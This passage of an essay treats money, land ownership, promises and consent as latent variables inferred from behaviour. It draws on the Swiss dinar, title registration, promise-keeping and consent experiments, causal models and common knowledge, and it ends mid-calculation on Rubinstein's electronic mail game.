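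The official dinar had the government's backing but held its value much less well than the Swiss dinar. Saddam's government printed notes to cover its deficits, and the face value of cash in circulation rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later. The two currencies had started at par, but by 2003 a Swiss dinar was worth about 300 official ones. Nobody had printed Swiss dinars since 1989, so their number could only fall as notes wore out.

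In 1993 the old 25-dinar note legally stopped being money, but people in northern Iraq still expected one another to accept it, so it remained money there for another decade. Across the internal border, in the south, the law and people's expectations changed together, as later happened in India.

Expectations about future law still mattered to the Swiss dinar, though. In May 2002 a dollar bought about 18 Swiss dinars. A year later, when the war that removed Saddam ended, it bought about 6. In the months before the war, the currency strengthened along with the price of a contract that would pay out if Saddam lost power by the end of June 2003. King attributes this to holders' growing expectation that a new government would honour the notes. The holders were right, since in July 2003 the occupying authorities announced a new dinar and offered 150 official dinars' worth of it for each Swiss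 one. Such expectations explain the rise in value better than they explain why a grocer accepted the notes in 1994, when Saddam's removal was a distant prospect.

The exchange is a further test, because it replaced every note. A family that handed in its Swiss dinars received different notes worth the same total amount at the announced rate.

| Episode | Object | Law | Expectations | What the status followed |
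|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a stone on Yap | Unchanged, and in the same place | No written law | Changed: people now knew of a new owner | Shared knowledge |
| India, November 2016 | Unchanged | Changed | Changed the same night | Law or expectations, which the case can't separate |
| Northern Iraq, 1993 | Unchanged | Changed: Baghdad withdrew the note | Unchanged | Expectations |
| Iraq's new dinar, 2003–04 | Replaced | Changed | People trusted the exchange | The amount each holder was owed, at the official rate |

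The status did not follow the object in any of these cases. A note's printed design still matters, because shopkeepers use it to recognise the notes that people expect to pass on. Forgers in Iraq concentrated on the official 10,000-dinar note, which was easy to copy, and dealers valued it below the same sum in 250-dinar notes.

### What people call money

Economists would say that India's cancelled notes stopped being money, at least in shops, but ordinary speakers are less sure. In *Money on My Mind*, Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025) ran four studies with Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

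In the first, 195 people read about "post-America", a society that has collapsed along with its central bank. Its people trade with cigarettes or shells, and nobody uses dollars. Participants rated the statement "This is money" for each object on a scale from 1 to 6. Cigarettes or shells averaged 4.48 when they were used as payment and 1.62 when they weren't. Dollar bills averaged 3.75, but few people chose a middling rating, with about 28 per cent choosing the lowest and 37 per cent the highest. Nearly everyone agreed that dollars no longer *counted* as money in post-America, and the statement that they did averaged 1.57. So a large group thought that the bills were money but didn't count as money there.

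Because these participants may just have been used to dollars, the second study told 206 people about an imaginary island where X-shaped metal objects served as "kayan", the local money, until shells replaced them. The results were almost the same, with 3.68 for the abandoned objects and 4.32 for the shells. Across the two studies, roughly 40 per cent of participants judged objects only by their current position in society, 25 per cent only by what their makers intended, and 30 per cent by both. Education, age, income and politics didn't predict who took which view.

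The third study separated current position into use and recognition. It described eight objects to 198 people. The objects covered every combination of three properties: whether people originally made the object as a means of payment, whether they use it as one now, and whether local norms and the government recognise it as one. One was a $500 bill showing William McKinley that is now found only in museums. The midpoint of the scale was 3.5.

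| Properties of the object | Average rating as money |
|---|---|
| Made as money | 3.07 |
| Used as money | 3.17 |
| Recognised as money | 3.86 |
| Made and used | 4.17 |
| Made and recognised | 5.09 |
| Used and recognised | 5.15 |

Recognition had the largest effect, and it was the only property that raised an object above the midpoint by itself. But about 42 per cent of participants belonged to a group that treated use alone as enough. In northern Iraq, local people recognised Swiss dinar notes but no government did. The study doesn't show how participants would have judged these notes, because it always changed local norms and government recognition together.

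In the last study, 195 people each named three properties of money. The most common answer was that people exchange it for things, with 75 mentions, followed by "paper" with 68. Participants named material properties, such as being green or having a serial number, 38 per cent more often than social ones, such as being valuable. When other participants judged which properties belong to money by its nature, 96 per cent included exchange, 66 per cent included being paper and 61 per cent included being green.

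Guala and colleagues conclude that people think of money mainly as a position in society and, more weakly, as a kind of manufactured object. Each idea corresponds to a variable that explains a different set of observables. "Accepted here now" explains what people's responses have in common when someone offers them a note, while "made by a mint or a state printer" explains why the notes' portraits, ink and serial numbers occur together. One word can serve for both ideas because the two variables nearly always agree in a working economy. Once a government cancels a note, they no longer agree, and whether the note is "still money" depends on which variable the speaker has in mind.

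The participants were all judging invented stories, and they may have used the word "money" loosely, the way people call a broken broom a broom. Even then, two speakers who agree on every fact about post-America can disagree about whether a dollar bill there is money, so a translator has to find out which latent each of them means.

### Possession, neighbours and the register

To find the owner of a piece of land, a person can look at who possesses it, ask the neighbours or search a register.

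Possession is the easiest sign of ownership to observe, but tenants, borrowers and squatters all possess land that isn't theirs. Neighbours can usually tell a tenant from an owner, and because there are many neighbours, one person's mistake does little harm. Courts can also accept this kind of local knowledge as evidence. In 1992 the High Court of Australia recognised the Meriam people's title to Mer Island, although the state of Queensland argued that no such title had ever existed. The court relied on evidence of how the islanders had long lived, including their villages and their customs about who was to live where. But outsiders can't easily get this knowledge, and a bank in a distant city can't question a village before every loan.

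Written records establish who owns land in one of two ways. Where the law relies on deeds, a seller produces the documents for past transfers, and the buyer's lawyer checks that they form an unbroken chain. The documents are evidence of who owns the land, and if one of them is a forgery, the buyer may get nothing. Robert Torrens introduced a different system in South Australia in 1858, and England and Wales now have something similar. Under both systems, entry in the register makes someone the legal owner. If the registrar enters the wrong person, that person holds the legal title until someone gets the register corrected.

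Suppose that the register and the deeds name different people for one field in a hundred, and that each field has only two possible owners. Under the deeds system, someone who has seen only the register is left with

h(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

of uncertainty about the owner. Under title registration that uncertainty is zero, and someone who has seen only the deeds has the 0.08 bits instead. The country could switch from one system to the other without altering a word in any document. After the switch, a thousand neighbours who all believe that the field is Ann's can't outvote an entry that names Ben.

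Title registration makes ownership certain without making it widely known. Banks, buyers and courts all consult the register, so the registered owner is almost an exact natural latent over what they do. Neighbours may never look at it, so a modeller who watched only them would find a variable for whoever seems to be in charge of the land. That person is usually, but not always, the registered owner.

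A community that relies on one decisive record also risks losing it. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed the county's land records. Private firms that searched titles for buyers had made their own summaries, and carried some of them out of the burning city. These summaries had no official standing before the fire, but Illinois then passed a law that allowed courts to accept them as evidence. Chicago's landowners kept their land because the summaries could replace the lost records.

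Records can also fail when two of them survive and disagree, as happened in a dispute over 23 hectares of farmland in Berkshire, England. The registered owner was a property company, J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd. A neighbouring family, the Grahams, grazed the land under an agreement that ran out at the end of 1983, and Pye refused to renew it because it hoped to get permission to build. The Grahams kept farming there anyway. Hedges surrounded the fields, and only the Grahams had a key to the gate on the road. Pye did almost nothing about the land for well over a decade.

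In 1995, someone who wanted to buy those fields would have searched the register and written to Pye, even though anyone who wanted to walk across them would have had to ask the Grahams.

The House of Lords decided for the Grahams in 2002. Under the law that applied, an owner who left a squatter in possession for twelve years lost the right to recover the land, even if the register still named that owner. Pye complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this violated its right to property, and lost in 2007 by ten votes to seven.

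By then Parliament had changed the rule for registered land. A squatter can now apply to become the owner after ten years, but the registrar must first notify the registered owner, who can usually defeat the application by objecting. The owner then has two years to have the squatter removed. Under this rule Pye would almost certainly have kept the fields, even with the hedges, the padlock and the register entry unchanged.

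## Are a promise and an act of consent known to a community or only to two people?

Pye and the Grahams disagreed about who owned the fields, but anyone could look at the hedges, the padlock and the register. A promise made in conversation may leave nothing for others to see. Suppose Ben meets Ann on the lane and promises her a day's work on Saturday. Everyone in the village knows what a promise is, but only Ann and Ben know about this one. Consent can be even more private. When a patient signs a form before an operation, she may be the only person who knows whether she wants it.

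### One promise, two witnesses

Let Λ be whether Ben made the promise, and suppose a modeller starts with even odds. Ann's conduct is evidence, since she stops looking for a hired hand, and so is Ben's, since he turns down other work for Saturday. The miller has heard nothing, so watching him (X) leaves the modeller as uncertain as before:

H(Λ | X) = 1 bit

Redundancy has to hold for every observable, so a single villager who doesn't know about the promise keeps it from being a natural latent of the whole village. It could still be a natural latent over the conduct of Ann and Ben alone, as Eisenstat's theory allows. The practice of promising is much easier to find, because villagers constantly make, keep and complain about promises in front of one another.

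Two witnesses are too few for pooling to help much. Suppose Ann and Ben each misremember one time in ten whether there was a promise. Either account alone leaves the modeller with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The accounts contradict each other 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), which returns the modeller to even odds. On average the two accounts together leave 0.26 bits, whereas 25 villagers with the same error rate left four millionths of a bit about the owner of a field. If Ann tells the miller and he tells everyone else, the village gains dozens of witnesses, but they all depend on Ann's memory, as they once depended on the steward's word.

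Roman law eased the problem with a fixed form of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the jurist Gaius on the *stipulatio*, in which one party asked "Do you solemnly promise conveyance?" and the other replied "I solemnly promise conveyance". Because the reply repeated the question, a bystander who overheard only the reply could still tell what the speaker had promised, but the form didn't help if nobody else was present.

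### Does a promise need a practice?

Hume thought that promises, like property, rest on convention. He wrote that a promise is "not intelligible naturally, nor antecedent to human conventions". Someone who makes a promise uses a form of words that will lose him people's trust if he doesn't keep it.

The American philosopher John Rawls made the idea more precise in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). He treated a promise as a move that only the rules of a practice make possible, like striking out in baseball or, in Searle's example, checkmate. On this view, in a society without the practice of promising, Ben could tell Ann what he intends to do on Saturday, but he couldn't promise to do it.

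The claim that promises exist only within a practice is separate from the claim that the practice makes them binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds only the second claim in Hobbes. He thought people promise by transferring their natural rights, but that promises based on trust are worthless until a state can punish those who break them. Rawls later explained the obligation to keep promises by fairness, arguing that someone who breaks a promise takes advantage of a valuable practice that other people keep up.

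The appeal to fairness doesn't seem to explain why Ben wrongs Ann in particular if he stays in bed on Saturday. Everyone who keeps promises has helped to keep up the practice, so the miller would seem to have the same complaint. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) defends the practice view against this objection. It argues that the rules of promising give Ann in particular a claim on Ben, and that by ignoring it he treats her as undeserving of the equal treatment the rules specify.

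Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts views based on a practice with the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. He had defended the second kind of view since 1990. Roughly, if Ben deliberately leads Ann to expect his help, knowing that she wants to be sure of it, and both understand what he is doing, he must help unless she releases him. This principle doesn't mention a practice. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace objected that it is circular, because Ann can be sure of Ben only if she thinks he is bound to help, but the principle doesn't bind him until she is sure.

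Seana Shiffrin, in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (2008), avoids the circle by denying that Ann has to believe Ben. Suppose he has let her down so often that she doesn't believe him when he promises again. He still owes her the work, because he has given her the right to decide whether he comes, whatever she expects him to do. Shiffrin argues that people need to be able to bind themselves in this way to have close relationships on equal terms. Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, instead traces the obligation to the promisor's state of mind. On this view, to promise is to express a resolution to do something, and resolving already commits a person to doing it.

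Commerce provides the best evidence for the practice view. A lender can sell a loan, and the borrower then owes money to a buyer he never promised anything. A court can also cancel a bankrupt's debts even though the lenders never released him. Lewinsohn argues in *By Convention Alone* that theories that don't appeal to a practice can't explain the moral effect of the sale or the cancellation. Loans that people sell also have to leave records, so of all promises they come closest to ownership in how many people can verify them.

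The dispute matters less for redundancy than one might expect. If Hume and Rawls are right, the whole village has to know the rules of promising, but Ann and Ben can still be the only people who know that Ben made a promise.

### A spear and a boomerang

Scanlon's test case involves no shared practice. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) describes two strangers from different lands who stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's weapon at his feet. The owner of the spear leads the owner of the boomerang to believe that he will get his boomerang back if he throws the spear across. He throws it, but the spear's owner picks it up and walks off into the woods, leaving the boomerang where it is.

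Scanlon thinks that the man with the spear has done the same kind of wrong as someone who breaks a promise, although he and the boomerang's owner share no institution. Defenders of the practice view can agree that he behaved badly and call it deceit. That reply works if he never meant to return the boomerang. But if he did mean to, and changed his mind only once he had the spear, he told no lie, and Scanlon's principle still explains what he did wrong. Defenders of the practice view need another explanation, such as a general duty not to let others lose by relying on you, but it's unclear why that duty wouldn't also cover ordinary promises.

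Hume's account of why people keep promises also doesn't easily explain promises between strangers. Liberman (2020) counts a passing traveller as a hard case for it, since someone who will never see these people again has no reputation among them to protect. Shiffrin's theory doesn't require a convention either, but she regards strangers as a poor model for promising and thinks it matters most between people who already have a relationship.

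My neighbour's handshake may mean nothing abroad, but the men at the river understood each other. If Scanlon is right, a hunter from a third country who watched them could recognise the obligation without learning any local code. One man's reassurance and the other's reliance on it would be a clue that means much the same everywhere, like the harvest in the stone villages. If Rawls is right, the hunter could work out only what each man expected.

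### Obligation or expectation

Economists have tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they don't want to disappoint anyone. The answer shows which variable explains people's conduct, but it can't show what makes a promise binding.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students in California play a game once in anonymous pairs. Player A could opt out, which gave each player $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave A $12 unless it came up 1. An A who got nothing couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1. In some sessions, B could send A a written message before A chose.

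Without messages, 20 of 45 B's chose to roll (44 per cent). With messages from B, 28 of 42 did (67 per cent). When opting out paid $7 instead of $5, the share was 25 per cent without messages and 49 per cent with them. Across the two versions with messages from B, 79 per cent of the 48 B's who made a promise rolled, compared with 33 per cent of the 43 who didn't. Messages from A to B made no significant difference.

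Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of giving people less than they expect. Write τ for B's estimate of how likely A thinks B is to roll. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so a B who doesn't roll believes that A is $10τ short of what A expected. If B feels each missing dollar as a loss of γ dollars, B rolls when

14 − 10γτ < 10

or γτ > 0.4. A person with a γ of 0.5 will roll only if τ is above 0.8, and a promise can push it there. When the researchers paid B's to guess what A's had guessed, those who rolled did give higher figures, 73 per cent against 45 in the $5 version with messages. But people who plan to roll may simply assume that others expect it of them. The promise and the expectation also arrived together, so the experiment couldn't show which of them had the effect.

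Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them by switching partners. In Jena, Germany, 192 students played eight rounds of a similar game, each time with someone new. Pairs exchanged short messages before a computer picked one member as the chooser. In half the pairs, the computer then gave the chooser a different recipient. Choosers knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier messages, which they did 96 per cent of the time. Recipients never learned whether they had been switched, so a promise from a previous partner raised their hopes as much as one from the current partner.

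| Chooser's situation | Estimate of how strongly the recipient expected a roll (0 to 1) | Share who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Had promised this recipient | 0.80 | 73% |
| Had promised someone else, and another person had promised this recipient | 0.76 | 54% |
| Had promised someone else, and nobody had promised this recipient | 0.62 | 52% |
| Had promised nobody, and kept the same recipient | 0.60 | 52% |

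Someone else's promise raised the chooser's estimate from 0.62 to 0.76 but hardly changed what the chooser did, while the chooser's own promise did affect the choice. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their word for its own sake, and that the obligation they feel is to the person they gave it to.

The extra rolls therefore depended on whether this chooser had promised this recipient, which the recipient didn't know. Someone who had received a promise still had one bit of uncertainty about whether the person who made it was now choosing, so during the game only the chooser had the information that Ann and Ben share.

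A defender of guilt aversion can answer that people feel guilty only about hopes they raised themselves. Later experiments give this some support, because promisors who had reason to think the other person expected less of them behaved differently even though they had made the same promise. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Guilt aversion and moral commitment*, find both motives, with guilt aversion stronger in men and moral commitment more important for women. Reputation seems to explain less of the effect in the original game. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the game with a procedure that hid each player's choices even from the experimenters, and the results were statistically indistinguishable.

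The words alone may not be enough either. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg 2008), B could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had when nobody could send messages. An observer who treated a ready-made "I promise" as equal to one B had written would predict far too much cooperation.

These experiments also allow a rough check on redundancy. Going by the counts in the 2006 experiment, seeing whether B rolled reduces an observer's uncertainty about whether B had promised from 1.00 to 0.83 bits. In Vanberg's unswitched pairs, it falls from 0.71 to 0.69 bits. Many people rolled without having promised, and some broke their promises, so an observer learns very little from one act. Ben's day in Ann's field would be better evidence, because few people do a neighbour's harvesting for nothing. But he might have come out of kindness, and an observer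 would have to know what neighbours in this village normally do for one another.

### Is consent in the mind or in the act?

The philosopher David Owens treats promising and consent as powers of the same kind. Ben gives Ann a say over what he does when he makes her a promise, and a patient who consents to surgery permits the surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault. In both cases a person changes what someone is obliged or allowed to do, apparently just by choosing to. Philosophers disagree about whether the choice has to be expressed to have this effect.

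On the *mental-state view*, consent is an attitude, such as intending that the surgeon operate or giving up one's objection to it. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander have defended versions of this view. Suppose a patient decides that she wants an operation, but her message never reaches the surgeon, who operates anyway. He has been reckless, yet it seems wrong to say that he operated against her will. The right is hers, so her own decision should be enough to waive it. The view also explains why signing a consent form doesn't count as consent if the person thinks she is signing for a parcel.

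Alan Wertheimer argued for a *communicative view*, on which consent is an act such as saying yes or signing. Consent changes what other people may do, so they need a way to know about it. A patient who has privately decided to have the operation hasn't yet given the surgeon permission, just as Ben hasn't promised to help if he has only decided to. And if the patient clearly and freely says yes while privately hoping the surgeon will refuse, the surgeon has good reason to think he may operate.

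The *combined view* requires both the attitude and the act. It is appealing because a silent wish and an insincere signature each seem to lack something, and it seems reasonable to insist on both when the wrong would be as grave as cutting someone open without consent. On this view, though, a careful surgeon can operate without consent and have no way of finding out. Its defenders can call him blameless, but they have to accept that he wronged his patient.

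M is 1 if the patient is willing and 0 if not, and E is 1 if she has said yes and 0 if not. Consent is M on the mental-state view, E on the communicative view, and M × E on the combined view. The three agree whenever willing patients say yes and unwilling ones don't. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) notes that some courts define consent by the attitude and others by the expression.

A hospital may record a patient's consent on the form, in her notes and on the checklist in the operating theatre. These entries all derive from her yes, as the villagers' conduct derived from the steward's word. Together they can make E almost certain, but no number of them can provide more information about M than her yes did.

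People often say yes without much enthusiasm. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Roseanna Sommers* describes laboratory experiments in which almost everyone handed over their phone when a researcher asked to search it, although far fewer people in a separate group thought such a search was reasonable. If 97 people in 100 say yes, the answer has an entropy of only 0.19 bits, which is the most information it can give about what anybody wanted.

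### What people count as consent

Many philosophers agree that consent must be competent, informed and free, whether it is an attitude or an act. By that standard, a lie about something that matters to the decision invalidates consent, just as a threat does. Sommers tested whether ordinary Americans agree.

In one story, Marvin will have ankle surgery only if his insurance covers it. His doctor knows that it doesn't but says that it does, and Marvin agrees. When 97 people rated whether Marvin had consented on a scale from 0 to 100, their average was 67 and the most common answer was 100. The averages were 73 for a couple who bought a house after the seller lied about termites, and 82 for a man who let the police in after they lied about what they were looking for. The average was 77 for a woman who refused to sleep with married men but agreed to sleep with one who lied to her about being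 married. The same participants rated his lie 85 out of 100 for wrongness, so they weren't excusing him. A nationally representative sample also saw consent in most such cases.

To check whether participants meant only that the person had said yes, Sommers compared two versions of a story in which a surgeon removes a bunion while the patient, Sophia, is under anaesthetic for something else. In one she has refused because of the cost, and in the other she has agreed because the surgeon lied about the cost. The consent rating was 8 when she had refused and 42 when she had agreed. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating when he had lied than when she had refused (5.0 against 6.2 on a seven-point scale), so they gave some moral weight to agreement obtained by a lie.

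The figure of 42 is below the midpoint, however, and 60 per cent of those who read about the lie would still have found the surgeon liable for battery when asked to imagine themselves as jurors. In the version where Sophia refused, 69 per cent would have. The difference could be due to chance. These results support the claim that people give some weight to a yes obtained by deception better than they support the claim that most people treat it as full consent.

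Threats lowered consent ratings much more than lies did. When a man got a woman to sleep with him by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret, the average rating was 31, compared with 76 when he lied about being married. An earlier group had judged the threat and the lie about equally wrong. The woman said yes in both stories, so defining consent as saying yes can't explain the gap. The philosophers' standard can't explain it either.

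Some lies do cancel consent in people's eyes. In one story from the last experiment, which had 604 participants, Brett volunteers for a medical examination because he wants students to learn from it. The professor lies either about which part of Brett's body he will examine or about whether the students will learn anything. Participants thought the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but they saw less consent when the professor lied about the body part, saying abdomen and then examining his ears. People seem to care more about whether someone agreed to the basic act than about whether it served that person's reasons for agreeing. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, found that a separate linguistic test of how people describe actions, based on the word "by", predicts these judgements. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept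 of Valid Consent*, add that laypeople care whether a person was capable of deciding autonomously, not whether the actual decision was autonomous.

American law differs from the views of both the philosophers and the public. Courts usually let a deceived buyer cancel a contract and a deceived patient sue, but by one count only seven states treat every fraud as cancelling consent to sex.

| How someone obtained a yes | Standard philosophical view | American law | Average public rating of consent (0 to 100) |
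|---|---|---|---|
| Lied about whether insurance covered surgery | No consent | Fraud generally cancels consent | 67 |
| Lied about being married, to get sex | No consent | Most states don't treat the lie as cancelling consent | 77 |
| Threatened to reveal a secret, to get sex | No consent | Not rape in most states | 31 |
| Impersonated a woman's boyfriend, to get sex | No consent | Rape or another crime in some states | 26 |

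A record of the answer would contain the same word in all four cases. "Consent" may therefore name at least three latents: whether someone said yes, whether they freely agreed to the basic act, and whether they knew everything that mattered to them. Legal effect would be a fourth, since it varies by state and by subject. All four agree when an honest surgeon treats a willing adult, so a modeller who saw only such cases couldn't tell which one a speaker meant.

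People also distinguish between kinds of consent in contracts. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, reports that most people find consent to standard terms less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms, yet would hold the customer to both. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that clauses consumers never read when signing still influence them afterwards, even in cases of fraud. The psychologist Vanessa Bohns, in Medical Xpress (2021), suggests also studying whether people feel that they have consented, which may not match the legal tests of competence, knowledge and freedom.

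### What the records leave out

The theories differ over which evidence an observer would need, and over how badly the records would mislead someone who had nothing else.

| View | Where the evidence is | Is one piece enough? | What someone with only the records would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise: Hume and Rawls | Words or gestures that count as promising, and what both people do later | Yes, if it is the words and the observer knows the practice | Written promises exist and spoken ones don't |
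| Promise: Scanlon | What one person did to reassure the other, and whether the other relied on it | Seldom, because the obligation depends on what both understood | Someone offered an assurance, but perhaps nobody believed it |
| Promise: Shiffrin | The exchange in which one person gave the other a right | Yes, if it shows that exchange clearly | Much the same as for Hume and Rawls, though no practice is needed |
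| Consent: mental-state view | The patient's thoughts, and her own account of them | Only her thoughts, which nobody else can see | Everyone who signed was probably willing |
| Consent: communicative view | Her yes, nod or signature | Yes, if it was genuine and free | Everyone who signed consented, which is usually right |
| Consent: combined view | Her thoughts and her expression of them | Only to rule consent out, when either is missing | Everyone who signed consented, which is too many |

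Suppose a patient signs a consent form in a language she can't read, because a nurse is waiting and she doesn't want to make a fuss. The form is complete and the notes agree with it, so an auditor would find nothing wrong unless they asked her. The mental-state and combined views imply that she hasn't consented. Even a defender of the communicative view might deny that her signature expressed agreement to an operation she couldn't have identified.

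Forms can also change how people weigh the other evidence. In experiments reported in *Forms of Commitment* (Sommers and Bohns, 2026), people felt more pressure to allow a phone search when the request came in writing, and they saw written consent as more binding than spoken consent. They also gave less weight to what someone had said aloud once a form was involved. A hospital that introduces a form to make consent easier to verify may therefore get more signatures from reluctant patients, and its staff may take a patient less seriously when she says she has changed her mind.

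Ben's promise on the lane has the opposite problem: he meant it and Ann believed him, but someone who searched every record in the village would conclude that he owed her nothing. If an illness wiped out Ann's memory of the conversation, only Ben would remember the promise, and he could stay at home on Saturday without anyone complaining. If he forgot as well, the promise would no longer exist on Ferraris's theory, which requires some record or memory of the act. On Shiffrin's view, Ben had given Ann a right, and it's much less clear that forgetting could take it away.

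## Does it matter that the concept helps to cause the behaviour it describes?

If everyone in the village forgot all they knew about barley, it would still grow in Ann's field. But if they forgot what ownership was, Ben would have no reason to lead his cows around the field, and the field would stop being Ann's. In the thread *Problems Involving Abstraction?* on the web forum LessWrong, the answer *How do socially-constructed concepts work?!* explores this difference by imagining an alien AI that can watch the Earth but can't affect it.

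The alien would soon find the concept of a tree useful, because on seeing a trunk and leaves it could predict that there were roots. The concept of Christmas would also be useful, since people in many places change their behaviour every 365.25 days. But unlike trees, Christmas exists only because people have the concept of it. Adulthood lies between the two, because children grow up whatever anyone thinks, but societies set the age of adulthood differently. To predict whether someone may sign a contract, the alien has to know the age that person's society has set.

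The tentative answer is that an observer who only predicts can treat all three concepts alike, since Christmas is a pattern in human behaviour just as trees are a pattern in organic matter. Anyone who intervenes has to distinguish them, because persuading a whole country that Christmas falls in January would change when Christmas happens, while persuading it that firs are shrubs wouldn't change the firs. People therefore have a motive to fight over concepts that shape behaviour in this way. For example, a 17-year-old who wants to vote might dispute the definition of adulthood.

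The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* distinguishes the construction of representations from the construction of human kinds or traits. People constructed the category of trees only in the first sense, by deciding where trees end and shrubs begin. Chairs are a harder case, because nobody would make one without the idea of a chair. But if everyone lost that idea, existing chairs would still hold a person's weight. If everyone lost the idea of money, banknotes would still exist but would no longer be money.

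### The same data from different causes

Mediation and redundancy are conditions on a probability distribution, so they are blind to what causes what. The miller and the tax clerk from the earlier example, who picked the same owner nine times in ten, can illustrate this. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. One graph for the village has ownership upstream of what both men do:

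the miller's payment ← the owner → the clerk's bill

In another, each man responds to what he expects of the other:

the miller on Monday → the clerk's expectations → the clerk on Tuesday → the miller's expectations → the miller on Wednesday → …

The first step of the second graph alone can produce the same figures as when each man knew the owner and made his own mistakes. Suppose the miller pays Ann or Ben with even odds, for no particular reason, and nine times in ten the clerk bills the same person. Then both men choose Ann 45 per cent of the time, both choose Ben 45 per cent of the time, and they disagree in the remaining 10 per cent.

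Discarding records is a third way to get them. Suppose the two men choose independently, by tossing coins, but the tax office throws away eight out of every nine records in which the names conflict. The men agree half the time, yet they agree in 90 per cent of the surviving records.

| What links the two men | Agreement in the records | Chance that the clerk bills Ben if someone bribes the miller to pay Ben |
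|---|---|---|
| Each knows the owner and sometimes slips | 90% | 50% |
| The clerk copies the miller | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing, but the office discards most conflicting records | 90% | 50% |

A modeller can add a hidden two-valued variable to any of these villages and get the same errors as those calculated earlier for ownership (zero for mediation and 0.298 bits for redundancy). In the first village, that variable is the owner. In the other two, it corresponds to nothing that anyone there knows or has written down. The modeller can tell the second village from the first by the bribe, but not by watching the records alone.

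Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove that the same thing happens in much larger systems. They start from a simple model of magnetism in which many tiny magnets each tend to line up with all the rest. The formula would do equally well for villagers who follow one another. Let xᵢ be +1 if villager i treats the field as Ann's and −1 if as Ben's, and let c be the strength of their influence on each other. Leaving aside any preference the villagers have of their own,

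P[x₁, …, xₙ] ∝ exp(c · (x₁ + … + xₙ)²)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". There is no hidden variable here, only people affecting people. But the mathematician Mark Kac noticed that the exponential of a square can always be rewritten as an average over a new variable θ:

exp(s²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2sθ − θ²) dθ

If s is √c times the sum of the xᵢ, then for any fixed θ the term exp(2sθ) splits into one factor for each villager. So once θ is known, the villagers are independent, as mediation requires. The rewritten formula is a version of the Rasch model, which psychologists use to infer a person's hidden ability from their test answers. Kruis and Maris show that selective records can also produce the formula, and conclude that researchers in different fields have been using one model under three interpretations. When some villagers influence each other more than others do, the formula can still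 be rewritten this way, but it may need several hidden variables.

Mutual influence can also produce redundancy. If the influence is strong and the village is large, nearly everybody ends up on the same side, and an observer can tell which side from the majority in any group of 25. "The side the village has settled on" is then close to a natural latent over the majority verdicts of two such groups. But it only summarises what people are doing, and it would be odd to call it the cause.

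Both graphs can be right about the same village over different periods. Ownership affects this week's behaviour, but it results from a long history of earlier behaviour, which shaped what people now expect. Dates in the records may help a modeller to trace these causes, but they can mislead. If the clerk always changes his bills a day after the miller changes his payments, the clerk may be copying the miller, or news of a sale may reach the mill first.

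### Knowing that others know

Unlike the behaviour of gas molecules, convention centrally involves people's expectations about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Hume as perhaps the first to say explicitly that coordination depends on people knowing what to expect of each other. Lewis also required common knowledge, in which everyone knows that the others know, and so on without end. The redundancy condition for a natural latent requires only that an observer be able to infer the status from each person's conduct.

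Common knowledge of a fact doesn't imply that an observer could infer it from any one person's behaviour, or the reverse. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, mention residents of an apartment building who each see an act of vandalism in the courtyard through a crack in the drapes. If they all moved their bicycles indoors the next day, an observer could infer the vandalism from what any one of them did, although none of them knows that the others saw it. Conversely, the whole village may have been at Ann's wedding, so that the date is common knowledge, yet nothing they do around her field reveals it.

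The gap between the two conditions can be dangerous for a currency. Suppose every shopkeeper in a town has privately heard that a certain note will soon be worthless, and each believes that nobody else has heard. They may all go on accepting the note, expecting to pass it to someone who doesn't know. A modeller would find it accepted everywhere, as it was last month. Then the mayor reads the same news aloud in the square. The only thing the shopkeepers learn is that the others know too, and by the afternoon nobody will take the note. A model with a variable for "accepted" but none for what people think others know would not have predicted this.

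### A hundred confirmations and no agreement

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that people can have many layers of knowledge about what the other knows and still be unable to act on it. *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) works through a version in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. Each day is either an A day, with probability 0.51, or a B day. On an A day, each player gets 2 if both choose A. On a B day, each gets 2 if both choose B, and choosing A is worth 0. On either kind of day, a player who chooses B alone loses 4.

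Only Lizzi finds out which kind of day it is. On a B day her computer sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until the network loses a message. The network loses each message with a small probability ε, say 1 per cent. Each player can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

On an A day, Lizzi's computer sends nothing and she chooses A. If Joanna has received nothing, it is 99 per cent likely to be an A day, so she chooses A as well. Now take a B day on which Lizzi's computer has sent the first message and received no reply. Either the network lost the message, with probability ε, or it delivered the message and lost Joanna's confirmation, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that it lost the message is therefore

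z = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) ≈ 0.503
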